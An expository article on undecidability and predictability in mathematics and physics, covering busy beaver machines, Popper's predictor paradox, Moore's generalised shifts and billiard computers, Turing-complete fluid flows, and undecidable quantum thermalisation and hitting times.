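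The longest known halting runs have too many steps for anyone to have watched them finish. Researchers find their lengths by proving rules that let them skip enormous numbers of steps at once, so these runs all have excellent shortcuts.

As of 30 October 2026, nobody knew whether 608 six-state Turing machines ever halt, counting equivalent machines as one. One of the hard cases, Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, ... It halts if at any point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this becomes less likely as the run continues. Antihydra therefore almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved it.

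We can prove that some machines never halt, but no fixed set of axioms is enough to prove this for every machine that never halts. Suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and could prove, for every machine that never halts, that it never does. We could then run any machine while searching through all possible proofs. Either the machine would stop or we would find a proof that it never does, so we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So if a set of axioms proves only true statements, there is some machine that never halts, and the axioms cannot prove that it never does.

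Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) put the smallest size at which this was known to happen at 643 states, and Blanchard and colleagues mention a 432-state machine then still awaiting verification. Stronger axioms can settle these cases, but there are other machines they cannot settle. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a 493-state machine never halts, but that even the standard axioms with a powerful extra assumption about infinite sets cannot prove this.

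### A predictable system with an undecidable future

Undecidability does not require irreducibility. A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step shows n after n steps, so its state is very easy to predict.

We can write the complete record of a Turing machine's run as a number. The record lists the tape, the head's position and the internal state at every step. We can check whether a given number is a valid record of machine M halting from a blank tape by checking that the first entry is M's starting configuration, each later entry follows from the one before by M's table, and the last is a halting configuration. The counter eventually shows every number, so it shows a record of M halting exactly when M halts. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every M, whether the counter will ever show such a record.

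This may look like a trick because the counter stays the same while the question changes with M. Physicists more often fix the question and vary the starting state. For a fixed set of target numbers, whether the plain counter ever reaches one is decidable. It always does if the set is infinite, and otherwise it does unless it starts beyond the largest target.

The question can stay the same for every Turing machine if the machine is part of the state. Let the state be a pair (m, t), where m is a number that stands for a Turing machine and never changes, and t goes up by 1 at each step. After n steps the state is (m, t + n), which takes one addition to compute. The question is whether t ever equals a number that encodes a record of machine m halting. Starting from (m, 0), t reaches every natural number, so the answer is yes exactly when m halts. No algorithm can therefore answer the question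 for every starting state.

Azadi claims to prove that if a long-run question about an agent and its environment is undecidable, the combined system must evolve irreducibly from some starting states. The pair (m, t) is a counterexample, because the question about it is undecidable even though every starting state has a shortcut. The pair fits Azadi's definitions, which allow an agent that only keeps the number m and an environment that only counts, and which fix the question while the starting state varies.

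The proof assumes that a shortcut exists and uses it to check the state at times 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer turns out to be yes. Ordinary simulation can do the same, only more slowly. Deciding the question also requires a way to confirm a no, and the proof only describes what would follow "if we could" construct one. A shortcut does not provide it, because there are still infinitely many times to check. The proof also relies on a set of starting states whose individual questions are undecidable. This set is empty, because for any single question there is a program that prints the right answer.

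Azadi could also require the agent to be universal. If the agent can also simulate other machines efficiently, some of its runs must take a lot of computation to predict, but this follows from the hierarchy theorem, not from undecidability.

### A costly run with a known end

The converse fails too. We can attach a clock to a universal machine and set the clock to any number T at the start. The clock goes down by 1 with each step of the machine's computation. When the clock reaches 0, the whole system goes blank and stays blank.

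This system always ends up blank, so its fate is obvious. We can also decide whether it ever enters a given region, as long as we can check whether a state belongs to that region. We run the system for T steps, check each state, and then check the blank state.

Finding the states before the end can still take a great deal of computation. A clock setting with 100 binary digits allows about 10³⁰ steps, enough for the machine to work on a very hard problem. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no method can find the state for every choice of starting state and time before T in a number of steps polynomial in the number of digits needed to write that starting state and time.

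This example has no shortcut that works for all starting states, but each individual run eventually becomes trivial. The automaton described earlier, which works through hard problems forever, is an example of irreducibility in a single endless run. Its answers provably take a lot of computation to predict, yet we know from its design that it will never die out.

### Predicting from inside the system

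A real predictor, unlike Laplace's demon, is part of the world, and its predictions can affect what happens. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict itself, even under classical mechanics. Takács sets out the argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Popper assumed that the predictor knows all physical laws and can do all the relevant mathematics, but is a physical part of the system it predicts. Once another system learns of a prediction, that system's behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to predict itself. Popper used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that it cannot.

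Takács illustrates the problem with a box that has a red and a blue bulb. At 11:59 the predictor must press a button to show which bulb will be lit at noon. A simple circuit detects the choice and lights the other bulb. The box is deterministic, but the predictor's answer is always wrong, however much it knows. After pressing blue, the predictor may know that the red bulb will light, but it can't give that answer with the button.

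Stefaan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers concluded in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, the other system learns the prediction in time, and that system is set to do the opposite. An outside observer who kept the prediction secret would have no difficulty. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that secrecy may not help, because a system that can run the predictor's own algorithm can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. The program q in the halting proof is constructed in the same way.

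Gijsbers's box works only if it can finish running the algorithm before noon. Another predictor could run the same algorithm, reverse its answer, and be right about this box. So no single box defeats every predictor, even though each predictor of this kind fails on some box. Takács draws the stronger conclusion that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. But the box follows fixed laws throughout, so this conclusion depends on defining "scientific determinism" to include predictability from within.

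Some predictions still come true after everyone has heard them. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win p per cent of the vote, and the announcement shifts the result to f(p) per cent. If f is continuous, then f(p) = p for some p between 0 and 100, and the pollster will be right if she announces that figure. The box with two bulbs has no such answer, because each colour leads to the other.

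*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a more general treatment that does not mention algorithms. Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U, X and Y. X gives the device's setup, including the question put to it, and Y gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ of Γ, some setup guarantees that the device answers yes exactly when Γ = γ. This standard is generous because the device's answers count even if they are right by accident.

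Wolpert's first theorem, which already appears in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), is that every device fails to infer some quantity. The proof takes that quantity to be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup in which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible. Adding a second device to cover the first one's failures doesn't help, because the two together count as a device, so the theorem applies to them as well.

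The second theorem concerns two devices, A and B, and assumes that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose each could infer the other's answer. We could then set up B so that its answer always equals A's, and set up A so that its answer is always the opposite of B's. Since the two setups are compatible, some possible history contains both, and in that history the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite, which is impossible. So at most one of the devices can infer the other.

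Both theorems would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, even though exhaustive simulation could in principle settle every halting question there. They also apply to devices more powerful than any Turing machine, and to devices that give their answers after the event. They rule out a guarantee of correct answers to every question. The first proof uses a question about the device's own answer, and a device that fails on that question could still predict every eclipse.

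## How can a single moving particle behave as a computer?

In 1990 Cristopher Moore, then a graduate student at Cornell University, designed a machine whose only moving part is a particle bouncing between fixed walls. He started from a standard model of chaos in which prediction takes almost no calculation. He changed the model just enough to make it compute, then arranged mirrors so that a particle bouncing off them follows the modified model.

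### The horseshoe map

The standard model is the horseshoe map, which the mathematician Stephen Smale introduced in the 1960s. It stretches a square into a long strip, bends the strip into a horseshoe and lays it back over the square, with the bend sticking out. Most points eventually leave the square. The points that stay inside for all past and future time form a Cantor set, a set of points with gaps at every scale.

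The points that remain inside after one step lie in two separate bands, which we can label 0 and 1. For each point of the Cantor set, we write down which band it occupies at every step. Let a₀ be its band now, a₁ its band one step later and a₋₁ its band one step earlier. This gives a string of digits that is endless in both directions, with a dot to mark the present:

… a₋₂ a₋₁ . a₀ a₁ a₂ …

The digits to the right of the dot give one of the point's coordinates and the digits to the left give the other. Digits farther from the dot affect the point's position less. After one step, a₁ describes the present, so the map shifts the string one place to the left.

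The map is chaotic because distant digits, which make almost no difference to the starting position, move towards the dot. Predicting t steps ahead therefore requires about t digits of the starting position. But anyone who has those digits needs no further calculation, because digit i after t steps is digit i + t at the start. For example, digit 3 after a million steps is digit 1,000,003 at the start.

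Many long-run questions are just as easy to answer. A point returns to its starting place after n steps exactly when its string repeats every n digits, so there are 2ⁿ such points and we can list them all. Moore calls the system "chaotic, but not complex". He notes that horseshoes occur in many physical systems, including damped pendulums and the beams of particle accelerators.

### Rewriting before shifting

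Moore's generalised shift adds a rewriting step. It reads a fixed, finite group of digits around the dot, replaces them, and then shifts the whole string left or right. The digits it reads determine both the replacement and the shift. In symbols, a string a becomes σ^F(a)(a ⊕ G(a)), where G(a) is the replacement, ⊕ means writing it over the old digits, and σ^F(a) shifts the result left by F(a) places, or right if F(a) is negative.

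His example reads one digit to the left of the dot and two to the right:

| Digits read | Replacement | Shift by one place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.11 | right |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | left |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | left |
| 0.11 | 0.00 | right |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | left |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | right |
| 1.10 | 0.11 | left |
| 1.11 | 0.01 | right |

The string …0001.1000… is a fixed point of the map. The table replaces the digits around the dot, 1.10, with 0.11, giving …0000.1100…. It then shifts the string one place to the left, which gives …0001.1000… again.

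Other strings take longer to return. The one below, with 0s everywhere else, comes back after seven steps.

```
step 0     10.101
step 1    111.11
step 2     11.001
step 3    100.11
step 4     10.000
step 5      1.011
step 6      0.0101
step 7     10.101
```

The horseshoe's lookup no longer works, because the map may rewrite a digit many times on its way past the dot. The periods are also irregular, and the first few that Moore lists are 1, 1, 7, 7 and 16.

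The example is also reversible. After a shift to the left, the digit just right of the dot is always 1, and after a shift to the right it is always 0. We can tell from that digit which way the string moved, and from the digits next to it which row of the table was used, so we can undo the step. The map for a particle moving without friction must be reversible, because two different frictionless motions can never merge into one.

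### Fitting a Turing machine into the string

Moore did not claim that this small table is universal. For universal computation he used larger tables that imitate Turing machines. A Turing machine's head normally moves along a fixed tape, but it makes no difference if the head stays at the dot and the tape moves instead. Moore writes the machine's internal state s immediately after the dot, followed by the symbol t₀ under the head:

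… t₋₂ t₋₁ . s t₀ t₁ …

Suppose the machine is in state A and reads a 1, and its rules tell it to write 0, enter state B and move right. The generalised shift replaces A1 with 0B and shifts the string to the left:

… t₋₁ . A 1 t₁ …  →  … t₋₁ . 0 B t₁ …  →  … t₋₁ 0 . B t₁ …

The head is now over t₁, and the new 0 is just to its left. If the machine has to move left instead, the generalised shift replaces `t₋₁ . A 1` with `B . t₋₁ 0` and shifts the string to the right. A Turing machine has finitely many states and symbols, so a finite table covers every case, and we can write each state as a group of binary digits. If the machine is universal, this one table is enough for all programs.

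An ordinary input fills only a finite part of the tape and leaves the rest blank. Its string therefore ends in 0s in both directions, and the corresponding point has coordinates that can be written exactly as fractions. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) requires an algorithm that produces such exact coordinates in finite time. Without this requirement, someone could write the entire future of a computation into the starting digits, and a plain shift could read it out.

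### From digits to a square

To turn strings into positions, we can use base three, writing each 1 as a 2:

y = 2(a₀/3 + a₁/9 + a₂/27 + …)
x = 2(a₋₁/3 + a₋₂/9 + a₋₃/27 + …)

The fixed string …0001.1000… becomes the point (2/3, 2/3). All strings with 1.10 around the dot lie in a block 1/3 wide and 1/9 high, with its lower left corner at that point. Replacing 1.10 with 0.11 moves the block 2/3 to the left and 2/9 up. Shifting the string to the left then makes the block three times as high and a third as wide, and returns its corner to (2/3, 2/3). Any other point in the block ends up three times as far above the corner as before and a third as far to the right.

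Each of the table's eight rows moves one block in this way. Moore's version follows the folds of the horseshoe, so it also turns some blocks over. Base-three numbers without the digit 1 leave gaps between the blocks, which give room to join the separate movements smoothly. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2025) states the modern form of the result, that every reversible generalised shift extends to a smooth, area-preserving map of a disc. Such maps later helped mathematicians construct fluid flows that compute.

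This would not work for a cellular automaton, which rewrites every digit at once, including the distant ones that describe the finest details of the position. Its map therefore does not look like simple stretching at any magnification. Moore notes that such a map is continuous but nowhere differentiable. A generalised shift only moves the distant digits, so at small scales its map just stretches and squeezes.

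### Mirrors and walls

Moore's particle moves at constant speed in three dimensions and repeatedly passes upwards through a flat window. The point where it crosses the window gives x and y. Walls above the window send the particle along a route that depends on which block it crossed. The walls also rearrange and stretch the blocks, and guide the particle back to the window from below. Each circuit performs one step of the generalised shift.

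Flat walls can slide a block sideways, and a pair of parabolic walls with the same focus and axis can stretch it. A parabola reflects every path parallel to its axis through its focus. If the path starts at a distance d from the axis and the parabola's focal length is f, it crosses the focus at an angle θ to the axis, where d = 2f tan(θ/2). A second parabola, facing the first and with focal length f′, makes the path parallel to the axis again at a distance d′ = 2f′ tan(θ/2). Therefore

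d′ = (f′/f) d.

If f′ is three times f, every distance triples exactly, and reversing the path divides distances by three. Moore needs only a finite number of these mirrors, one set for each block.

Reif, Tygar and Yoshida independently found a similar construction for light, which they first presented in 1990 and described in *Computability and Complexity of Ray Tracing* (1994). They store one half of the tape in each coordinate of a ray as it passes through a square window. Two flat mirrors meeting at a right angle read the symbol under the head by sending rays from the two halves of the window in different directions. Each of the machine's internal states has its own box of mirrors, and the ray travels from box to box, whereas Moore writes the state on the tape.

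Not every arrangement of mirrors can do this. Reif and colleagues also showed that if the mirrors are flat, at rational positions, and all parallel or perpendicular to each other, an algorithm with a modest amount of memory can always determine whether a ray will reach a given point.

In his last step, Moore replaces the hard walls with steep but smooth hills of potential energy, so that the particle feels ordinary forces. He says only that we can "soften" the walls, which needs more proof than he gives. Miranda and Ramos note that motion in a steep potential approaches billiard motion over finite stretches of time, except for paths that graze a wall. But the undecidable questions are about all time, and tiny differences between the two motions could eventually spoil the computation.

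In *On the universality of potential well dynamics*, Tao (2017) proved a related result by constructing a smooth potential in which, for any Turing machine and input, the machine halts exactly when a corresponding bounded trajectory enters a certain region. The particle may move in more than three dimensions, so the theorem supports Moore's idea but does not prove the three-dimensional version.

### What is undecidable about the motion

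The machine halts when its state digits take certain values, that is, when the particle crosses the window in a particular block. Whether the particle ever enters that block is therefore undecidable, even if its starting point has exactly known rational coordinates.

The same result applies to basins of attraction. The basin of a region is the set of starting points from which the particle eventually ends up there. In many chaotic systems a basin has a fractal edge, so a small error in the starting position can put a point on the wrong side. In Moore's system, no algorithm can correctly decide for every point whether it lies in the basin, even when the starting position is known exactly. He adds that, unlike many fractals, the basin never settles into a regular pattern under magnification, because new kinds of behaviour keep appearing at later times and finer scales.

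According to Moore, it is also undecidable whether a given point is periodic, and even whether the motion is chaotic. Chaos can depend on halting, for example, in a machine that moves back and forth over a slowly growing stretch of tape as it computes and runs off to the right forever if it finishes. While it computes, the total shift of the string stays small compared with the elapsed time. Once the machine runs off, the string moves left at every step, as in the horseshoe, and nearby points separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent for that starting point is therefore positive if the computation finishes and zero if it does not.

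Moore's statement that "virtually any question" about long-term behaviour is undecidable goes too far. The particle in his billiard never changes speed, for example, so we know its speed at every future time. He also says the need to simulate the system is what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, but undecidability alone does not rule out a shortcut.

### Complex motion with weak chaos

Moore's small example is less sensitive to its starting point than the horseshoe. Each shift to the left stretches one coordinate, and each shift to the right squeezes it back. How far nearby points separate therefore depends on the total shift Sₜ after t steps, counting left as positive and right as negative. On Moore's scale, each shift stretches by a factor of two, so nearby points separate by a factor of about 2^|Sₜ|.

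In the horseshoe, Sₜ equals t. In his simulations of the example, the string wandered left and right, and the size of Sₜ grew roughly like √t. After 10,000 steps this gives a total shift of around 100 places, so a forecaster would need only about 100 digits of the starting position, compared with 10,000 for the horseshoe. In other generalised shifts, Sₜ grows only like the logarithm of t, so nearby points separate as a power of t.

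In all these cases, nearby trajectories separate more slowly than exponentially, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. The horseshoe is far more chaotic by this usual measure, yet its future is much easier to work out once we know the starting digits.

### Computing on a flat table

Moore's window is two-dimensional, with one coordinate for each half of the tape. On a flat billiard table, the window is a line segment, so the particle's position has only one coordinate.

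Adejoh, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *How Pinball Wizards Simulate a Turing Machine*, use the ball's time of arrival as the missing coordinate. They split the tape into two stacks, each accessible only at its top symbol. The ball's position along the line encodes one stack, and its delay encodes the other. To add a 0 to a stack, the machine halves the number z that encodes it, and to add a 1, it changes z to (z + 1)/2. To remove the top symbol, it doubles z and subtracts 1 if that symbol was a 1. Their table needs one-way gates and either bumpers that change the ball's speed or walls that move.

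Miranda and Ramos showed in December 2025 that one particle and fixed walls are enough to make a computer. They encode the whole tape as a single number by taking symbols alternately from its two halves, in the order t₀, t₋₁, t₁, t₋₂ and so on. Shifting the tape would rearrange these digits in a very complicated way, so they keep the tape still and move the head. The particle's position along a segment from 0 to 1 then also records where the head is. The particle crosses the segment between 1/3 and 2/3 if the head is at cell 0, between 7/9 and 8/9 if it is at cell 1, and between 1/9 and 2/9 if it is at cell −1. Cells farther away have ever smaller intervals. Parabolic walls can move the head one cell to the right by multiplying the particle's coordinate by 3 if the head is at a negative cell, and otherwise by dividing the coordinate by 3 and adding 2/3.

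Each internal state of the machine has its own segment, and corridors connect the segments according to the machine's rules. Some corridors have to merge, which is possible only if the machine is reversible. Otherwise, two different paths would have to become one. Requiring reversibility doesn't limit which computations are possible, because Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that every Turing machine has a reversible equivalent.

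Reading a symbol is much harder than moving the head. If the head is at cell k (k ≥ 0), the wall has to deflect the particle according to digit 2k + 1 of the tape number. Miranda and Ramos use a wall made of tiny straight pieces, which lean one way where that digit stands for 0 and the other way where it stands for 1, so the particle bounces into a different corridor in each case. To change the symbol, they tilt the pieces slightly, so the particle lands a tiny distance to one side.

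Reading cell k takes 2²ᵏ pieces for each symbol, each 3^−(3k+2) times as long as the segment. On a segment one metre long, reading cell 10 takes more than a million pieces for each symbol, each about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ m long, smaller than a proton. The wall has to work for every cell, so it has infinitely many wiggles, which crowd together towards its two ends. It is smooth except at those ends, and an explicit formula describes it. The flat table needs one dimension fewer than Moore's version, but its walls must be infinitely detailed, whereas Moore's version uses finitely many simple mirrors.

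No algorithm can always tell whether a particle's path on this table is periodic, because the path is periodic exactly when the machine halts. The particle starts at right angles to a wall. If the machine halts, the particle hits another wall at right angles, retraces its whole path to the start, reverses again, and repeats this forever. If the machine never halts, the path never closes, because a reversible computation can repeat only by returning to its initial state, and Miranda and Ramos choose a machine whose rules never lead back to that state.

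Flat mirrors combined with lenses can replace the curved walls, as Adejoh, Jakoby and colleagues (2026) show in *The 2D Ray Tracing Problem Using ABCD Lenses and Mirrors*. A ray in two dimensions has a height and a slope, and these two variables can store the tape. The result answers a question Reif and colleagues left open, but it uses the standard approximation for thin lenses, which is accurate only for rays close to the lens's axis and nearly parallel to it.

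### Infinite precision and the three-body problem

All these machines need exact positions. The digits of a position encode the whole tape, including the blank cells beyond the input, so an error in a distant digit puts a wrong symbol in a cell that a long computation may reach. Quanta Magazine calls the infinite precision of Moore's starting positions unrealistic. Reif and colleagues say that their optical computer is impractical because light spreads out as a wave. They put its wavelength at around 10⁻⁷ m, so each coordinate on a window one metre wide could hold only about 23 binary digits before the digits became finer than the wavelength.

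The walls are also designed for the purpose, as Moore acknowledges. He nevertheless thought it plausible that a system as natural as the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies under their mutual gravity, could be just as complex, but he gave no proof. Miranda and Ramos offer some support by analogy. When bodies repeatedly pass very close to each other, their paths resemble a series of simple orbits joined by sudden changes of direction, much like a billiard path. But a billiard designer can choose the shape of every wall, while someone designing a gravitational system can choose only the masses, starting positions and velocities. Nobody has found a way to encode a universal computer in those numbers, and González-Prieto and colleagues list the universality of systems of gravitating bodies as an open problem.

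## Do fluids and quantum materials also have undecidable futures?

Some fluids and quantum materials do have undecidable futures, at least in theory. Moore asked in 1991 whether a flowing fluid could compute, and researchers have since encoded computers in the equations for ideal fluids and for quantum particles. As with Moore's single-particle machine, the proofs turn the halting problem into a question about the system. They show that no general method can answer that question for every system in a constructed family, but a particular flow or material may still be solvable. The results also differ in which quantities must be unlimited.

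| System | Question that no algorithm can always answer | What has to be unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Steady flow of an ideal fluid | Will a drifting particle ever reach a certain region? | Time |
| Ring of quantum particles | Does its average over time match its equilibrium value? | Time and size |
| Quantum system with a fixed law | Will it ever reach a certain state? | Time |
| Sheet of quantum particles | Does it take a minimum energy to excite it? | Size |

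### From a disc to a steady flow

An ideal fluid is incompressible, has no viscosity and obeys the Euler equations. In a steady flow, the velocity at each place never changes, so the flow itself is trivial to forecast, but the path of a particle drifting in it can be much harder to predict. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a steady ideal flow in which no algorithm can always tell whether a particle will reach a certain region.

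The construction starts with a reversible universal Turing machine and uses Moore's method to turn each of the machine's steps into a rearrangement of finitely many blocks in a square. It then extends this rearrangement to a smooth map of a disc around the square by shrinking each block to a speck, sliding the specks to their destinations without collisions, and expanding them into their new shapes. The rest of the disc stretches along with the blocks while the disc's edge stays still, and a final adjustment makes the whole map preserve area.

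The next step turns the map into a flow. The map is the end result of a gradual motion of the disc, which we can spread out along a cylinder so that height represents time. A particle in the cylinder rises steadily while moving sideways as the disc does at the corresponding moment. When it reaches the top, it has moved sideways as the map requires. Joining the top of the cylinder to the bottom gives a solid torus, or doughnut shape, and each trip around it carries out one step of the Turing machine.

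This flow also has to obey the Euler equations. In a steady flow with velocity u, a particle's acceleration is

(u · ∇)u = ∇(|u|²/2) − u × curl u,

where curl u measures the local rotation of the fluid. Only pressure pushes on an ideal fluid, so for a fluid of density 1 the acceleration must equal −∇p. If curl u points along u everywhere, the last term is zero, and a pressure of p = constant − |u|²/2 gives exactly the right push. Mathematicians call a flow with this property a Beltrami flow.

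The metric, the rule for measuring distances and angles, affects a flow's curl and therefore whether it is a Beltrami flow. John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist proved that every flow in a large class, called Reeb flows, is a Beltrami flow for some metric. Reeb flows come from contact geometry, the study of fields of planes that twist so strongly that no surface can stay tangent to them. Cardona and colleagues showed that adjusting the particles' speeds along their paths can make the flow around the torus a Reeb flow. They then placed the torus in a 3-sphere, a finite three-dimensional space without a boundary, and joined the flow smoothly to a simple circulating flow outside the torus.

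We can encode any program as a particle's starting point, whose coordinates we can calculate exactly. The particle enters a certain region of the torus if and only if the program halts. The flow and the region are the same for every program. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) adds that in some steady flows, no algorithm can always tell whether a particle's path is periodic.

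Cardona and colleagues were free to choose the shape of the space and its metric. Outside the torus they could keep the ordinary round metric of the 3-sphere, but inside it they designed the metric to suit the flow. Physicists usually start with a given space and look for flows that obey the equations in it. *Towards a Fluid Computer*, a later survey by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2024), describes a different construction in ordinary flat space. That flow has infinite energy, so no real fluid could move that way.

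In both constructions the velocity field never changes, and only the drifting particle carries out the computation. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) constructs a space in which the velocity field itself computes as it changes. The long-run behaviour of the whole fluid is then undecidable, but the space may need as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

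### Viscosity and blow-up

Real fluids have viscosity, which the Navier–Stokes equations include. Viscosity slows the flow on the 3-sphere until it can no longer compute. The viscous force on an incompressible fluid is −ν curl(curl u), where u is the velocity and ν is the viscosity. In this flow curl u = u, so the force is −νu and the velocity everywhere decays as e^(−νt). If the flow starts at M times its original speed, a particle will never travel farther along its path than it would in time M/ν at the original speed without viscosity. For example, if a trip around the torus takes one unit of time at the original speed, then with M = 1 and ν = 0.001 the particle completes only about a thousand trips, each of which is one step of the computation. Cardona and colleagues pointed out that a faster start allows more steps, but no single starting speed is enough for every program. They left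 open whether some other viscous flow with finite energy could be universal.

In 2025 Søren Dyhr, Ángel González-Prieto, Eva Miranda and Daniel Peralta-Salas found steady viscous flows that are Turing complete. These flows have zero curl, so the viscous force vanishes and the flow never slows down. On the 3-sphere, the only such flow is a fluid at rest, so they used other three-dimensional spaces, with a metric chosen to suit the flow. Viscosity alone therefore doesn't rule out undecidable paths, but nobody has shown that water in an ordinary tank can have them.

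Terence Tao suggested in 2014 that a fluid able to compute might help settle the famous question of whether a flow that starts out smooth can blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations, meaning that its velocity grows without limit in a finite time. He imagined a machine made of fluid that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself and passes its energy to the copy, which then does the same. If the first copy took one second and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many copies would appear within two seconds. Tao proved that a modified version of the equations can blow up in roughly this way.

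The original question now has an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations can produce a singularity in finite time. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that this can happen even without an outside force on the fluid. Both proofs have versions written for the proof checker Lean. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof did not need a computing fluid. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they first calculated an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists near it. The question carries a million-dollar prize, but Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*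 (2026), dated 4 December, announced no award and described the evaluation as unhurried.

These proofs establish that some flows blow up, but not whether an algorithm could determine which starting flows will. They also matter little for everyday forecasting. Tao (2026) wrote in September, before the announcements, that an example of blow-up would not radically change how scientists model the weather or the climate.

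### A computer hidden in a quantum ring

When a large, isolated quantum system starts out of equilibrium, quantities such as its total magnetisation usually move towards their equilibrium values and stay close to them. Physicists call this thermalisation. They expect almost all natural many-particle systems to thermalise, but some, including integrable systems, never do. No one has found a test that distinguishes the two kinds in every case.

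Shiraishi and Matsumoto (2021), in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization*, proved that no such test exists, even for a very restricted class of systems. They consider a ring of L sites, each with about 120 possible basic states. Each site interacts only with its two neighbours, and the interaction is the same all the way around the ring. All the sites except one start in the same state. They choose a quantity A that can be measured at a single site, average it over all the sites, and then average the result over time:

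Ā_L = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ ⟨A⟩ₜ dt,

where ⟨A⟩ₜ is the expected value of the site average at time t. Finally, they let L grow without limit. The system thermalises with respect to A if the result is the equilibrium value, which is the average of A over all states with about the same energy. The starting state and A are fixed, and only the interaction varies.

The difficulty remains even when borderline cases are excluded. The proof covers only interactions for which the long-time average is either within a small distance ε₁ of the equilibrium value or more than a larger distance ε₂ away. The theorem holds even if ε₂ is a million times ε₁.

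Shiraishi and Matsumoto build a computer into the ring by using some sites as tape and most of the others as indicators. Three Turing machines work on the ring in turn. The first reads a program, and the second, a universal machine, runs it. If the program halts, the third travels around the ring and switches every indicator from a state in which A is 0 to a state in which A is nonzero.

Almost all the sites start in the same state, so Shiraishi and Matsumoto store the program as a probability rather than as a row of different symbols. Each tape site includes a part that a measurement would find to be 1 with probability β, and the binary digits of β are the program. For the program 1011, β is 11/16, or about 0.69. The first machine estimates β from the proportion of 1s over a long stretch of tape. By their formula, reading four digits takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tape sites. The typical error in the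 proportion is then about 0.002, far too small to confuse 11/16 with 10/16 or 12/16.

In this version, the starting state contains the program. If we rotate the mathematical description of every site in the same way, all the programs can share one starting state, and the program becomes part of the interaction, as the theorem requires.

The interaction lets the ring move from each configuration of the computation to the next one or back to the previous one, so a computation with J configurations behaves like a quantum particle hopping along a line of J places. Averaged over a long time, the particle is about equally likely to be at each place. The long-time average of A is therefore close to its plain average over all the configurations.

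Suppose reading and running the program takes a million steps, and the ring has a billion indicators. The third machine takes about a billion steps to switch them, so this last stage accounts for about 99.9 per cent of the configurations. On average, half the indicators have switched, so the long-time average of A is about half its final value. To raise it to the full value, Shiraishi and Matsumoto make the third machine keep moving back and forth after it has switched every indicator, for a number of steps that grows like L². For a billion sites, this is around 10¹⁸ steps, so almost every configuration in the computation has all its indicators switched.

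The switched state is chosen to give A its equilibrium value, so the ring thermalises if the program halts. If the program never halts, the indicators don't switch, and A stays near 0, away from equilibrium. Whether the ring thermalises is therefore undecidable.

The order of the two limits matters. Shiraishi and Matsumoto first let time go to infinity for a ring of fixed size, then let the size grow. For any finite ring, a computer could in principle calculate the long-time average. But a program that halts may need a very large ring to finish, and a smaller ring would give a misleading answer. The size needed grows like the busy beaver numbers, so no algorithm can calculate how large the ring must be.

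### Particular systems that do thermalise

Shiraishi and Matsumoto describe their model as highly artificial and say that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a specific system thermalises. For example, they point out that one can use a Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false to design a ring that thermalises if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2021 nobody knew whether this ring would thermalise. In November 2026 Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the hypothesis, produced with an AI model, which shows that it does.

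Physicists can also prove thermalisation for whole classes of systems. In *Quantum thermalization must occur in translation-invariant systems at high temperature*, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2025) did so for particles with two basic states and local interactions. Their theorem requires a high effective temperature, the same interactions everywhere, and no exact resonances between energy levels. It covers typical starting states, not all of them. The computing ring falls outside this class because its sites have many more than two basic states and the energies of its hopping motion come in pairs, E and −E, so many of the differences between them are exactly equal.

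### How long until a quantum system reaches its target?

Thermalisation concerns an average over all time. We can also ask when a quantum system will first reach a particular state. Matsuura (2025), in *Undecidability of Hitting Times in Computably Described Quantum Dynamics*, defines the hitting time as the first time at which a measurement would find the system in a target state φ with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system starts in the state ψ, and U(t) describes how states change over a time t, then

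T = inf {t ≥ 0 : |⟨φ|U(t)|ψ⟩|² ≥ 1 − ε}.

If the system never comes that close to the target, T is infinite.

Matsuura proved that no algorithm can find T in every case, even for one fixed law that repeats every two units of time. Only the starting state and the target depend on the program, and the system reaches the target if and only if the program halts.

When T is finite in these constructed systems, we can find it by calculating the state at times 0, 2, 4 and so on until it matches the target. Finding T is therefore undecidable only because it includes the older question of whether the system ever reaches the target. Earlier researchers had shown that questions of this kind can be undecidable for quantum systems. Matsuura mainly adds that a single law is enough to make them undecidable.

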